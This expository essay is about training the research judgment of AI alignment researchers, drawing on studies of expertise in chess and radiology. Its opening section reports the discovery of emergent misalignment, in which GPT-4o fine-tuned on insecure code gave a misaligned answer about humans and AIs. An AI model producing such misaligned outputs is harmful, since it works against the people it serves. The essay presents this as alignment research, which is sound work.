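# Training the judgment of AI alignment researchers by making their mental models explicit

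## What research judgment is and why it is hard to learn

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to find out when a system does not. Some of this work consists of experiments on current AI models, and some is theory about systems that do not exist yet. In both, researchers repeatedly face decisions that no rule settles, such as which problem to take up or whether to spend another month on a surprising result. Research judgment is the ability to make these decisions well.

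After October 2024, Jan Betley and colleagues ran more experiments for a paper they had submitted but not yet released, on whether AI models can describe their own learned behaviour. For one experiment, Betley trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, intending to ask it about the code it wrote. Betley also happened to ask how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. This could easily have been a quirk of one question, so a colleague, Anna Sztyber, suggested checking whether the model really was misaligned. After some more prompting, it gave a clearly misaligned answer to a question about humans and AIs. The team had discovered that training an AI model on one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

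In *Finding emergent misalignment*, Betley attributes much of this to luck. The experiment had low priority, and Betley does not know why the question about values came up, since the plan was to ask about code. The team's final wording of the question about humans and AIs gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. At that rate, a researcher who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing odd. The decision to keep looking was good, but one success is weak evidence that the same people would decide well next time.

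### Taste, narrow and broad

Alignment researchers usually call research judgment "research taste", especially when they mean its fast, intuitive part. The *Research Taste* reference page on LessWrong, a forum many of them use, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), defines taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind uses the term much more broadly, for the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher through every ambiguous decision in a project. Betley's choice was a central case of taste in Nanda's sense, because it depended on telling an interesting anomaly from noise, but it was hardly a matter of taste in Olah's, since the team already had its problem.

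The difference matters when people try to measure taste, because someone could do well on one measure and badly on another. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark for AI models, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define taste as picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but they score only the experimental part. By their measure, a researcher who matches an expert's score with half the experimental computing has twice the taste. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) uses the word to mean judging which experiments are worth running before anyone knows their outcomes. *IdeaTaste* (2026) defines taste as whatever a research community goes on to do, so a high score means agreement with later papers and not necessarily better research.

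AI systems already show that kind of unevenness. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the experimental efficiency of frontier AI models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Yet in a risk assessment cited by Kanke, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading labs relied on AI agents to set research agendas.

Nanda breaks taste into four components. Intuition is the quick sense that a direction is promising or that an explanation is too simple. The conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of the domain, which researchers use to explain a gut feeling and sometimes to overrule it. In interpretability, which tries to explain what an AI model does from its internal parts, this knowledge includes how a transformer (the network design behind current language models) works and what each technique can reveal. The strategic picture is a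 grasp of which problems matter, what others have tried and what would count as new. Conviction keeps a researcher going when early results disappoint. Nanda is wary of conviction because people generally acquire it well before their intuitions are reliable enough to justify it.

Nanda groups all this under one name because he thinks good judgment is a fairly general skill, so improving one facet often helps with the others. This is an empirical claim, and a lot of advice about training depends on it.

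### Schemas and mental models

Psychologists have older terms that roughly fit Nanda's intuition and conceptual framework. A schema is an organised pattern of knowledge in memory that, once triggered, guides what a person notices and expects. *To update or to create?* gives the example of academics, who have sat through so many presentations that their "research talk" schema lets them anticipate how the next one will go.

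Schemas change what people take in. *Between the lines* (Peng, Logie and Della Sala, 2026) describes a study in which Frederic Bartlett had students read a North American Indian folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts". When the students retold it, they made it more like a conventional English story and preserved the supernatural parts especially poorly. The paper's first experiment gave Chinese readers a story set at the Mid-Autumn Festival, without naming the festival. About a third recognised it. Another third noticed nothing Chinese about the story and took the event for an ordinary dinner party or something like Christmas. Readers who worked out more of the cultural references also remembered more of the story, including parts unconnected with the festival. Better memory might have helped those readers recognise the festival, but the benefit appeared again when the researchers compared culturally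 familiar stories with unfamiliar ones. Two researchers looking at the same graph may likewise notice and remember different things.

Schemas can also limit what people remember. According to *Mental Schemas Hamper Memory Storage of Goal-Irrelevant Information*, schemas and current goals together steer attention, and when a schema is already enough for the task at hand, people tend to store less of the new information, even when it is relevant to the task. A researcher who knows what a training run normally looks like may therefore remember little about how a particular run differed.

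A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, which they can use to make predictions. *What are mental models?* traces the idea back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events. For example, a researcher might think that training an AI model on insecure code teaches it only to write insecure code. This mental model predicts that the AI model will give ordinary answers to questions about human values. Betley was surprised because a prediction of this kind failed. While schemas mostly operate automatically and may go unnoticed, people can put a mental model at least partly into words and then check it.

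People have trouble keeping more than one mental model in mind, though. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) gives this problem: Al is a blood relative of Ben, and Ben is a blood relative of Cath, so is Al a blood relative of Cath? Many people say yes because they picture a single line of descent, but Al and Cath could be Ben's parents. A hint that people can be related by marriage helps to prevent the mistake. In another set of puzzles, Princeton students drew the right conclusion about 75% of the time when the premises left two possibilities open, and less than 30% of the time when they left five. The same study found that diagrams can improve reasoning if their structure mirrors the situation. Logic puzzles are very different from research, but these results are at least a modest reason to think that putting a mental model on paper is worth the effort.

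### How long feedback takes

Nanda compares training one's intuition to training a neural network. Intuition starts out poor and improves with data, but the data arrive at different speeds. A programmer can find out within minutes whether a bug is gone, an experiment takes hours or days, and it may take months or years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing. Olah likewise says that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste each year. Both suggest faster substitutes, such as a mentor's opinion.

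A researcher who tests three ideas a year has only fifteen results to learn from after five years. If one researcher's ideas work half the time and another's work a third of the time, the first can expect seven or eight successes in those five years and the second five, but luck typically moves either count by about two. Neither could be at all sure from the record whether they were the better or the weaker researcher. By contrast, someone who reads an experimental result every other working day sees well over a hundred in a single year.

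This slow feedback is also hard to interpret. When a project fails, the idea may have been bad, the execution may have been poor, or the researcher may have been unlucky. Alignment adds difficulties of its own. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of judgments about AI safety proposals, points out that research on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future AI systems, and that detecting deception depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to an AI model. No experiment gives a clear score on questions like these, and asking experienced researchers doesn't reliably settle them, because they often disagree.

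### When intuition deserves trust

Experience sometimes produces reliable hunches anyway, and if it always did, none of this would matter much. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition, for instance among firefighting commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his documenting its failures. They set out to map their disagreement and found, to their surprise, that they mostly agreed, as they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009).

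Herbert Simon viewed intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the expert has stored in memory. It follows that a hunch deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had a real chance to learn them, which takes prolonged practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

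Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Klein's colleagues studied some who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive. Stock traders don't meet the regularity condition, because if public information predicted how a share would do, its price would already reflect that. But regularity doesn't require certainty, and poker players get better at spotting good bets even though good bets often lose.

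A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure of his judgments after seeing them.

Kahneman and Klein also think that expertise is usually patchy, or "fractionated". An auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. This counts against Nanda's view that judgment is a fairly general skill. An alignment researcher could become skilled at designing experiments, where results come back in days, and then bring the same confidence to choosing a research agenda, where they have found out whether they were right perhaps a dozen times in their life. Nanda may still be right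 about the conceptual framework, since someone who understands how transformers work can use that knowledge in both tasks, but gut feeling seems least likely to carry over.

Researchers, then, have far too little opportunity to learn to choose problems well. It is harder to say whether the environment is regular enough to learn from. If good alignment problems have stable, recognizable signs, as a burning building does before it collapses, more practice should help. But choosing a research direction might be closer to long-range political forecasting, where Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. In that case, practice would mostly increase researchers' confidence without improving their choices. The truth probably lies in between and varies with the kind of problem.

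Feedback can also be fast and plentiful and still teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments "kind" when feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the judgment it concerns, and "wicked" when feedback is poor, missing or misleading. His example is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing hands in between. This gave the patients typhoid, so the diagnoses always turned out to be right.

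*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) restates the idea as a comparison between the setting where a person learns and the setting where they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches or differs only by random noise. It is wicked if the information differs systematically, in which case a larger sample may not help. The paper's running example is a manager who hires people based on a test score and never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed.

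Experience can mislead researchers in several ways. Papers mostly report ideas that worked, so a student who learns taste from papers sees few of the failures. If a lab gives its favourite direction the best people and the most computing, the direction may do well for that reason alone. A researcher who drops a method after one bad experience never discovers whether the experience was typical, which psychologists call the "hot stove" effect. Lessons from one generation of AI models may not hold for the next.

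Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately building kind environments. In earlier work by Hogarth and Soyer, people who watched simulated outcomes of a chance process one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong. Nobody can simulate a research career this way, but before each experiment a researcher can write down what their mental model predicts and why, then compare the prediction with the result. A year-long project that ends with one ambiguous result may contain dozens of such predictions, many of which can be checked within days.

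There are two reasons to doubt that writing mental models down and testing them can replace some of the missing feedback. First, Kahneman and Klein note that skilled judges are often unaware of the cues that guide them, so the mental model a researcher writes down may not be the one behind their decisions. Second, predictions that can be checked in a week train judgment about things that happen in a week. If expertise is as patchy as Kahneman and Klein believe, a researcher could become very good at these predictions and choose problems no better than before.

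## Chess: how stored patterns help experts see and stop them seeing

Chess players get the feedback that alignment researchers lack. A player knows within hours whether they won, and a rating tracks their results against opponents of known strength. On the commonly used Elo scale, the average rated player has about 1500 points and the standard deviation is 200, so a grandmaster with 2500 points is five standard deviations above average. This feedback makes chess a good place to study how long experience in a kind environment affects a person's thinking.

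### What masters remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but they quickly thought of good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones.

De Groot also showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for between 2 and 15 seconds, then took it away and asked them to rebuild it. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), a review of theories of chess memory, reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after seeing the position for 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest player, who was still well above average, barely managed 50%.

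In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each saw positions with 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master had no advantage. The master's better memory was apparently limited to real chess positions.

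The master's score of 16 pieces was well below the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's best players had managed. Some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained of being unable to get the "sense" of them. The master's score rose to 81% with calmer positions from a puzzle book. The master recognised four of these nine positions but remembered them hardly better than the rest (83% against 79%), so recalling whole games can't explain the result.

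To find out what the master recalled, Chase and Simon timed the placing of each piece. They also had the players copy positions that stayed in view, and noted which pieces they placed after a single glance. In both tasks, pieces placed within about two seconds of each other tended to defend each other, stand side by side, or share a colour and type. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the last one little more often than chance would predict. Chase and Simon concluded that the pieces placed in each quick burst formed a chunk, a familiar group of elements stored and recognised as one unit. Over 75% of the master's chunks were of three kinds: chains of pawns, the usual arrangements around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

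### From chunks to templates

Chase and Simon built chunking theory on this. In rough outline, the theory is that a player looks at part of the board and unconsciously runs what they see through a series of quick tests, much as a botanist uses a key to identify a plant. If the tests lead to a stored chunk, short-term memory holds a pointer to that chunk instead of the separate pieces. Masters, like everyone else, can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but seven pointers can cover much of a board. The chunk also calls up an action, such as a move that often works in that arrangement, so a good move can come to mind before the player has calculated anything.

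By the theory's estimates, an expert needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks and at least ten years of practice. Learning one chunk takes about eight seconds. At that rate, 50,000 chunks would take about 110 hours, so most of the ten years must be spent on other things, such as encountering the patterns and learning how to respond to them.

Two kinds of experiment challenged this account. When Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds and do another task before recalling a position, their recall fell by only 6 to 8%, although the distraction should have erased a position held in short-term memory. Recall suffered little even when the task was to find the best move in a different position. In other experiments, players saw several boards in a row, for five to eight seconds each, and most could rebuild four or five of them with some accuracy. Seven pointers could not cover that many pieces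 unless each chunk was very large.

Gobet and Simon therefore extended the theory in *Templates in chess memory* (1996). When players meet a type of position repeatedly, its chunk can develop into a template, which has a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. The core might be the pawns that nearly always appear in a certain opening, with slots for the squares where a bishop tends to end up. Filling a slot takes about a second, much less than learning a new chunk. The template is stored in long-term memory, where distractions do less damage, and the player needs to keep track of only one template per board. It also links the pieces to the name of the opening and the plans that usually suit it. A template is a kind of schema, specified precisely enough for Gobet and Simon to program it into a computer. When they repeated the 1973 experiments in *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), they found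 that masters' chunks were substantially larger than Chase and Simon had reported.

### The test with random positions

Other psychologists thought that experts remember the gist of a position, such as its opening and the side where White is attacking, and don't need small patterns. Random positions can distinguish the two theories because they have no gist. If experts rely on gist alone, they should lose their whole advantage on these positions. If they have tens of thousands of small patterns in memory, a few will appear on a random board by chance, and experts should stay slightly ahead. A third theory was that experts have something like a mental chessboard on which they can quickly store any piece, which would keep them far ahead even on random positions.

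The textbook result that masters lose their advantage completely on random positions came from Chase and Simon's three players, and it fit poorly with their own theory. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's 1973 experiment. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 500 times. But the advantage was small. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece from a random position, compared with five more from a real one, and most of the experiments had too few players to detect a difference of that size.

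In the experiments for which Gobet and Simon had data on wrongly placed pieces, masters made no more of these errors than weaker players, which suggests that they weren't simply guessing more. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulations, the program also recalled random positions better as it learned more chunks from real games. The experiments didn't rule out that knowing the geometry of the board better may have helped masters somewhat.

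Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, studied tasks outside chess, such as recalling shuffled lines of a computer program or shuffled notes on a stave. Experts recalled more than novices in 49 of 55 samples. In the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was .41. Studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to .29, so expertise accounts for about 8% of the differences in recall.

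The correlation was .42 for games and .36 for programming. It was highest for music, at .69, perhaps because five notes on a stave can't be shuffled thoroughly. The estimates for sports and for a mixed group of other fields were lower and could have been due to chance. Sala and Gobet thought it unlikely that experts just have better working memory, since experts are usually older than novices and working memory declines with age.

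So gist alone can't explain expert memory. It may still matter a great deal, because shuffling the pieces destroys both small and large patterns, and we can't tell from the large drop in recall how much each contributed. David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, whose work appears in the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, argue that strategic knowledge explains part of the experts' advantage. Their example is the "bad bishop", a bishop on the same colour of square as several of its own side's pawns. An expert can recognise a bad bishop on two boards that share no visible pattern.

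Expertise therefore seems to consist of a great many small, specific patterns as well as larger schemas. De Groot made a related distinction between knowledge players can put into words and intuitive experience they can't. If research is similar, a mentor can explain a schema to a student in an afternoon, but the student will have to pick up most of the small patterns by looking at many results. Nobody has counted the chunks in an alignment researcher's memory, and the programmers in Sala and Gobet's analysis probably provide the closest evidence.

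### When the familiar solution blocks a better one

Stored patterns can also do harm. In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution comes to mind first and blocks a better one. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs that could all be solved by the same method. The next puzzles could also be solved by a shorter method, but over 80% of people missed it. Luchins then set a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve. Of the people who had practised the longer method, 64% failed, compared with 5% of those who had not.

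Luchins's subjects had only just learned their method, so the experiment showed little about experts. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) asked 34 strong chess players to find the shortest win in a position that contained a "smothered mate". In this famous sequence, White gives up the queen to force an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, then checkmates with a knight. The smothered mate took five moves, but a less familiar checkmate took only three.

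Players who missed the shorter win then saw a second version of the position, with one black bishop on a different square. The bishop now prevented the smothered mate but not the three-move win. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second version.

| Skill level | Standard deviations above average | Found the short win with the familiar mate available | Found it without the familiar mate |
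|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International Master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested in full | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested in full | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested in full | 0% |

Masters given a position with the smothered mate did about as well as Class B players given one without it, and the same was true of International Masters and Class A players. Bilalić and colleagues estimated that the familiar solution lowered performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player would have almost no chance of winning an actual game.

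The groups were small: the 50% was three of six International Masters, and the 18% was two of eleven Masters. Candidate Masters and Class C players both scored zero, so comparing them can't show how large the loss was. A second experiment, in which players were asked for the best move in five positions closer to ordinary play, makes the estimate more believable. One position was so easy that every expert solved it. On the other four, with a tempting alternative on the board, the top players found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Without the alternative, Class A, B and C players found it 91%, 66% and 47% of the time.

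Other experts did not predict this result. Bilalić and colleagues showed twelve strong players both solutions of the first problem and asked how many people at each level would find the shorter one. The players predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find it, and one insisted that no Master would miss it.

### Looking for alternatives without looking

Everyone who settled for the smothered mate had first searched for something shorter. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes another experiment, in which researchers tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters. Again, none found the shorter win when the smothered mate was available, while all of those who saw only the second version found it. The players who had the smothered mate available said they were looking for another solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares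 that mattered for the smothered mate, and they spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter win.

Bilalić and colleagues think that once a player recognises a situation, the schema for it steers attention towards whatever fits. The player then finds more evidence for their first idea and takes this as a sign that it was right. This is worrying for anyone who wants to train judgment by asking people how they think, because a researcher may sincerely claim to have considered other explanations for a result when they spent the whole time on the evidence for their first one.

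Familiar knowledge can also make experts reject a good plan. In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited twelve specialists in one line of play, who all knew a standard plan and a detail that ruins it. The specialists solved a position where the plan worked, then one where the detail ruled it out. The third position still contained the detail, but other changes had made it harmless. Four of the five grandmasters found that the plan worked again, and none of the seven weaker players did. Most players thought of the plan and dismissed it. An alignment researcher could make the same mistake by dismissing a method that failed on an older AI model, if the reason for the failure no longer applies.

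### Who escapes the effect

Chess players drop a familiar idea more easily when it is plainly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 novices on four problems. Each problem contained a move that looked like the start of a well-known checkmate but wasn't. In one problem this move was still good, though second-best, and eight players in each group chose it. These players kept looking at the corner of the board where the familiar move was, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In the other three problems the familiar move was a blunder. No expert played it, most novices avoided it, and both groups gradually turned their attention away from it.

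Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players get feedback from considering a blunder, because they work out what happens next, see that it goes wrong and start again. The study had only one problem with a decent second-best move, so something else about that position might explain the difference. If Sheridan and Reingold are right, though, researchers are most likely to get stuck on methods that work fairly well. They will soon drop a technique that gives nonsense, but could keep using one for years if its answers are plausible but incomplete. Sheridan and Reingold also suggest that a similar bias may affect radiologists who miss a second abnormality after finding the first.

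The strongest players were the least affected. In the first experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, each drop of 100 rating points cut the odds of finding the short win by a factor of about 3.7. All the players noticed the smothered mate first, and those who failed then searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically seven to ten seconds, so effort doesn't explain the difference. Bilalić and colleagues think the best players had the rarer solution more firmly in memory, so it came to mind in those few seconds.

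More expertise is therefore a partial remedy, but few people will ever have enough of it. Candidate Masters are already far better than most rated players, yet none of those tested found the short win. A researcher who has seen how a dozen research agendas turned out is unlikely to be as skilled at choosing agendas as a grandmaster is at chess.

### Do masters refute their own plans?

A more practical remedy might be to deliberately look for flaws in one's own ideas. People seem to be bad at this. In an experiment by Peter Wason, participants had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other triples. Many guessed that the numbers had to be even and tried triples like 10, 12, 14, which fitted that guess. The real rule was only that the numbers had to ascend, so they needed to try something like 3, 5, 7, which their guess ruled out.

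In *Chess Masters’ Hypothesis Testing*, Cowley and Byrne (2004) asked whether experts do better in their own field. They tested 20 Irish players and reported a comparison of five masters with five experienced novices. Each player thought aloud about three positions for three minutes each, then judged whether each sequence of moves they had considered would turn out well or badly for them. A strong chess program evaluated the same sequences. Cowley and Byrne counted a falsification when the player's and the program's evaluations of a sequence were both bad for the player.

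Masters averaged 3.2 falsifications and novices 1.2. Cowley and Byrne report a p-value of .039 from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .08, above the usual threshold of .05. Novices were also somewhat more likely to think a sequence was good when the program rated it bad, but that difference could easily have been chance. With five people in each group, this evidence is suggestive at best.

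It is also unclear whether the masters had a habit of looking for refutations or just knew more chess. The measure doesn't separate the two, because a novice who looked hard for the opponent's best reply and missed it would get no credit. Cowley and Byrne's other figures point towards knowledge. Masters agreed with the program on 6.6 sequences on average, and novices on 2.4. Without the falsifications, the averages are 3.4 and 1.2, nearly the same ratio as for the falsifications themselves, so the masters' advantage was about as large in recognising good and neutral sequences as in recognising bad ones.

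The players who missed the three-move checkmate fit this explanation too. They all had the right habit of looking further after finding a win, but it didn't help them. Cowley and Byrne had also given their players random positions, which they planned to use to separate the two explanations. If refutation depends on knowledge, masters should do less of it on a random board. If they still did more than novices, they might have a habit that doesn't depend on familiar patterns, though it might not carry over to anything besides chess.

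## Radiology: what experts miss and what training changes

Alignment researchers spend much of their time checking graphs and transcripts for anything odd. Radiologists do something similar with X-rays and scans, and psychologists have studied their mistakes closely. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 4% of readings in ordinary practice contain an error. Among images that contain an abnormality, the error rate is about 33% and has hardly changed in seventy years.

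Most of these errors are misses, and eye-tracking helps show how they happen. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, they look at it too briefly to take it in, with the cut-off somewhere between half a second and a second. In a decision error, they look for long enough but dismiss it. Telling people where to look can directly help only with search errors.

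The skill is also narrow. Waite and colleagues describe experiments in which radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in the picture books, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that expertise is patchy.

### The first half second

Radiologists often sense that something is wrong with an image before they can locate it. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tested this by showing experts chest X-rays for a fifth of a second. The experts correctly judged whether the X-rays were normal about 70% of the time. In later experiments, radiologists also did better than chance on mammograms (breast X-rays) shown for a quarter or half a second. Psychologists call this fast overall impression "gist" and compare it to recognising a beach or a forest at a glance.

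Kundel and Nodine proposed that experts reading a scan first compare the whole image with an internal picture of a normal scan, then look at the places that don't match. In later work by Kundel and colleagues, radiologists looked at the abnormality in a mammogram within one second in over 65% of trials.

Researchers disagree about whether the first impression includes a location. Karla Evans and colleagues think that it contains only a general signal that something is wrong, and that the radiologist then has to search for the cause. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) reviews their best evidence, which comes from images with nothing to locate. Radiologists beat chance when they saw only a patch of tissue without the tumour, or only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. They also rated normal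 mammograms as more abnormal if the woman developed cancer two or three years later.

These results show that gist can work without a location, but it might still include one when there is something to locate. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists briefly saw a chest X-ray with a nodule, a small growth, in one lung. Their attention shifted towards that side, although the nodule was irrelevant to their task. Oddly, when the X-ray was upside down, their attention shifted the other way. People without medical training showed no shift towards the nodule. The one-second result from Kundel's group doesn't settle whether gist includes a location, because people move their eyes two or three times a second and could have found the abnormality by searching. Most likely, gist sometimes includes a rough location.

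A researcher's feeling that a result "looks wrong" can carry information even if they can't explain it, but only a little. When the radiologists in that last study had to detect nodules in the briefly shown X-rays, they were right 64% of the time.

### Missing what nobody asked about

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something plainly visible because attention is on another task. In the best-known demonstration, people count the passes in a ball game, and about half miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the players.

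In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans, which show the body as a stack of slices, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of the average nodule, yet 20 of the 24 missed it. Eye-tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

All 25 people without medical training missed the gorilla too. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, point out that only four people noticed it, which is too few to tell whether the difference between the groups means that expertise helps slightly. They also review an online survey of 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees, in which the last chest X-ray contained a gorilla's head. Only 34 people mentioned it, and those with more than 15 years of experience did no better than those with five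 or fewer. Some may have seen the head without mentioning it, because the survey only invited comments on the case.

Radiologists may be better at noticing unexpected things that matter medically than at noticing a gorilla, which they never need to find. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training. Each radiologist clicked on every lung nodule they could find in a practice scan and six further scans. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodule. The radiologists then answered questions about whether that scan had shown anything else, including signs of breast cancer.

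Of the 50 radiologists, 33 had missed the tumour and 15 had missed the swollen lymph nodes. The tumour was outside the chest wall, where someone looking for lung nodules has little reason to look, which may be why more people missed it. The true miss rate could be slightly higher, because a few who said yes when asked directly about breast cancer had just said they noticed nothing else of medical interest.

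Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists, who had a list of possible findings to tick, including a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Only one missed the tumour and three missed the lymph nodes. None of them reported either problem in a normal scan, so they weren't ticking findings indiscriminately. This second study took place online and nobody had to mark nodules, so the list wasn't the only difference. Even so, the miss rate for the tumour fell from 66% to 3%, a far larger change than any effect of training in this field.

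More experienced radiologists were not clearly more likely to notice the tumour. Those who noticed it had 12.8 years of experience on average, and those who missed it had 12.1. With 50 people, the study was too small to rule out a difference of several years in either direction. The two groups were also about equally good at finding nodules. The number of scans people read may matter more. Those who noticed the tumour read about 55 chest scans a week and the others 33, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

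Some evidence, however, suggests that experience can reduce such misses. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Officers have good reason to expect a gun in a car, whereas a radiologist counting lung nodules isn't expecting a breast tumour. Experience may help mainly by widening the range of things a person expects.

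### Stopping after the first find

Radiologists are also more likely to miss an abnormality if they have already found another one. They call this "satisfaction of search" because they originally thought that a radiologist who had found something felt satisfied and stopped looking. A researcher who has found one bug in the code for a training run may also be more likely to miss a second.

For a long time the evidence was mostly against the original explanation. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added a fake nodule to chest X-rays that already contained a real abnormality. Radiologists detected the real abnormality less often when the nodule was present, but they spent just as long on the image. In another study, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities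 they missed.

Psychologists therefore proposed two other explanations. One is that finding a target makes people look for more of the same. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when these were similar to the first, such as two guns. The other is that the first target uses up attention and memory. People missed fewer second targets when an experimenter removed the first from the screen as soon as they found it. Adamo and colleagues concluded that no single theory explains all the results.

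More recent work has revived the original idea. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, asked 60 people without medical training to find faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Participants found 58% of the hard faces that appeared alone, but only 48% of the same faces when the photograph also contained an easy one. When they missed a hard face, they had searched for about 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing, and 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy face. Participants who usually kept searching longer after a first find tended to show a smaller drop in the share of hard faces they found, although the correlation was modest (−.32).

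Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version, and their detection of hard faces fell from 69% to 50%. They too stopped searching sooner after finding an easy face. Both groups had only about 30 seconds per picture on average, which probably encouraged them to stop early, so the results apply best to people working under time pressure.

Nobody has found a dependable remedy. Two studies by Berbaum's group found that a checklist made radiologists' performance worse, possibly because it disrupted their normal search. In another study, software that marked suspicious areas made no difference. Adamo and colleagues mention one unexpected success, in a study with another purpose, where radiologists made fewer of these errors when they described their search aloud. That result is encouraging for anyone who wants researchers to put their thinking into words.

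### Does it help to look everywhere?

Textbooks tell students to inspect the parts of an X-ray in a fixed order, so that they look at all of it and miss less. Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues tested this advice in two experiments in *Systematic viewing in radiology* (2015). In the first, they tracked the eye movements of 11 students, 10 trainee radiologists and 9 qualified radiologists viewing five normal chest X-rays. The qualified radiologists followed a more consistent order than the students but looked at less of the image (50% compared with 63%). They were also faster, and probably more accurate.

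Students shouldn't necessarily copy the experts, because an expert can ignore half an image only by knowing which half. In the second experiment, Kok and colleagues randomly assigned 75 medical students to one of three half-hour video lessons. One lesson taught students to search in a fixed order, another to divide the image into nine squares and inspect each, and the third to start with whatever caught their eye. After practising on five images, everyone searched 22 new ones for a total of 54 abnormalities.

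| Lesson | Share of the image looked at | Abnormalities found | Time until first looking at an abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever catches the eye | 60% | 47% | 6.7 seconds |
| All nine squares | 67% | 39% | 10.6 seconds |
| Fixed order | 65% | 45% | 12.0 seconds |

The students who tried to cover everything found the fewest abnormalities, about four fewer than those who looked in no set order. The small gap between students who followed a fixed order and those who followed none could have been chance. Kok and colleagues suggest that dividing the image into squares distracted students from its content. They also note that looking at an abnormality often isn't enough, since radiologists sometimes look at one for as long as five seconds and still don't report it.

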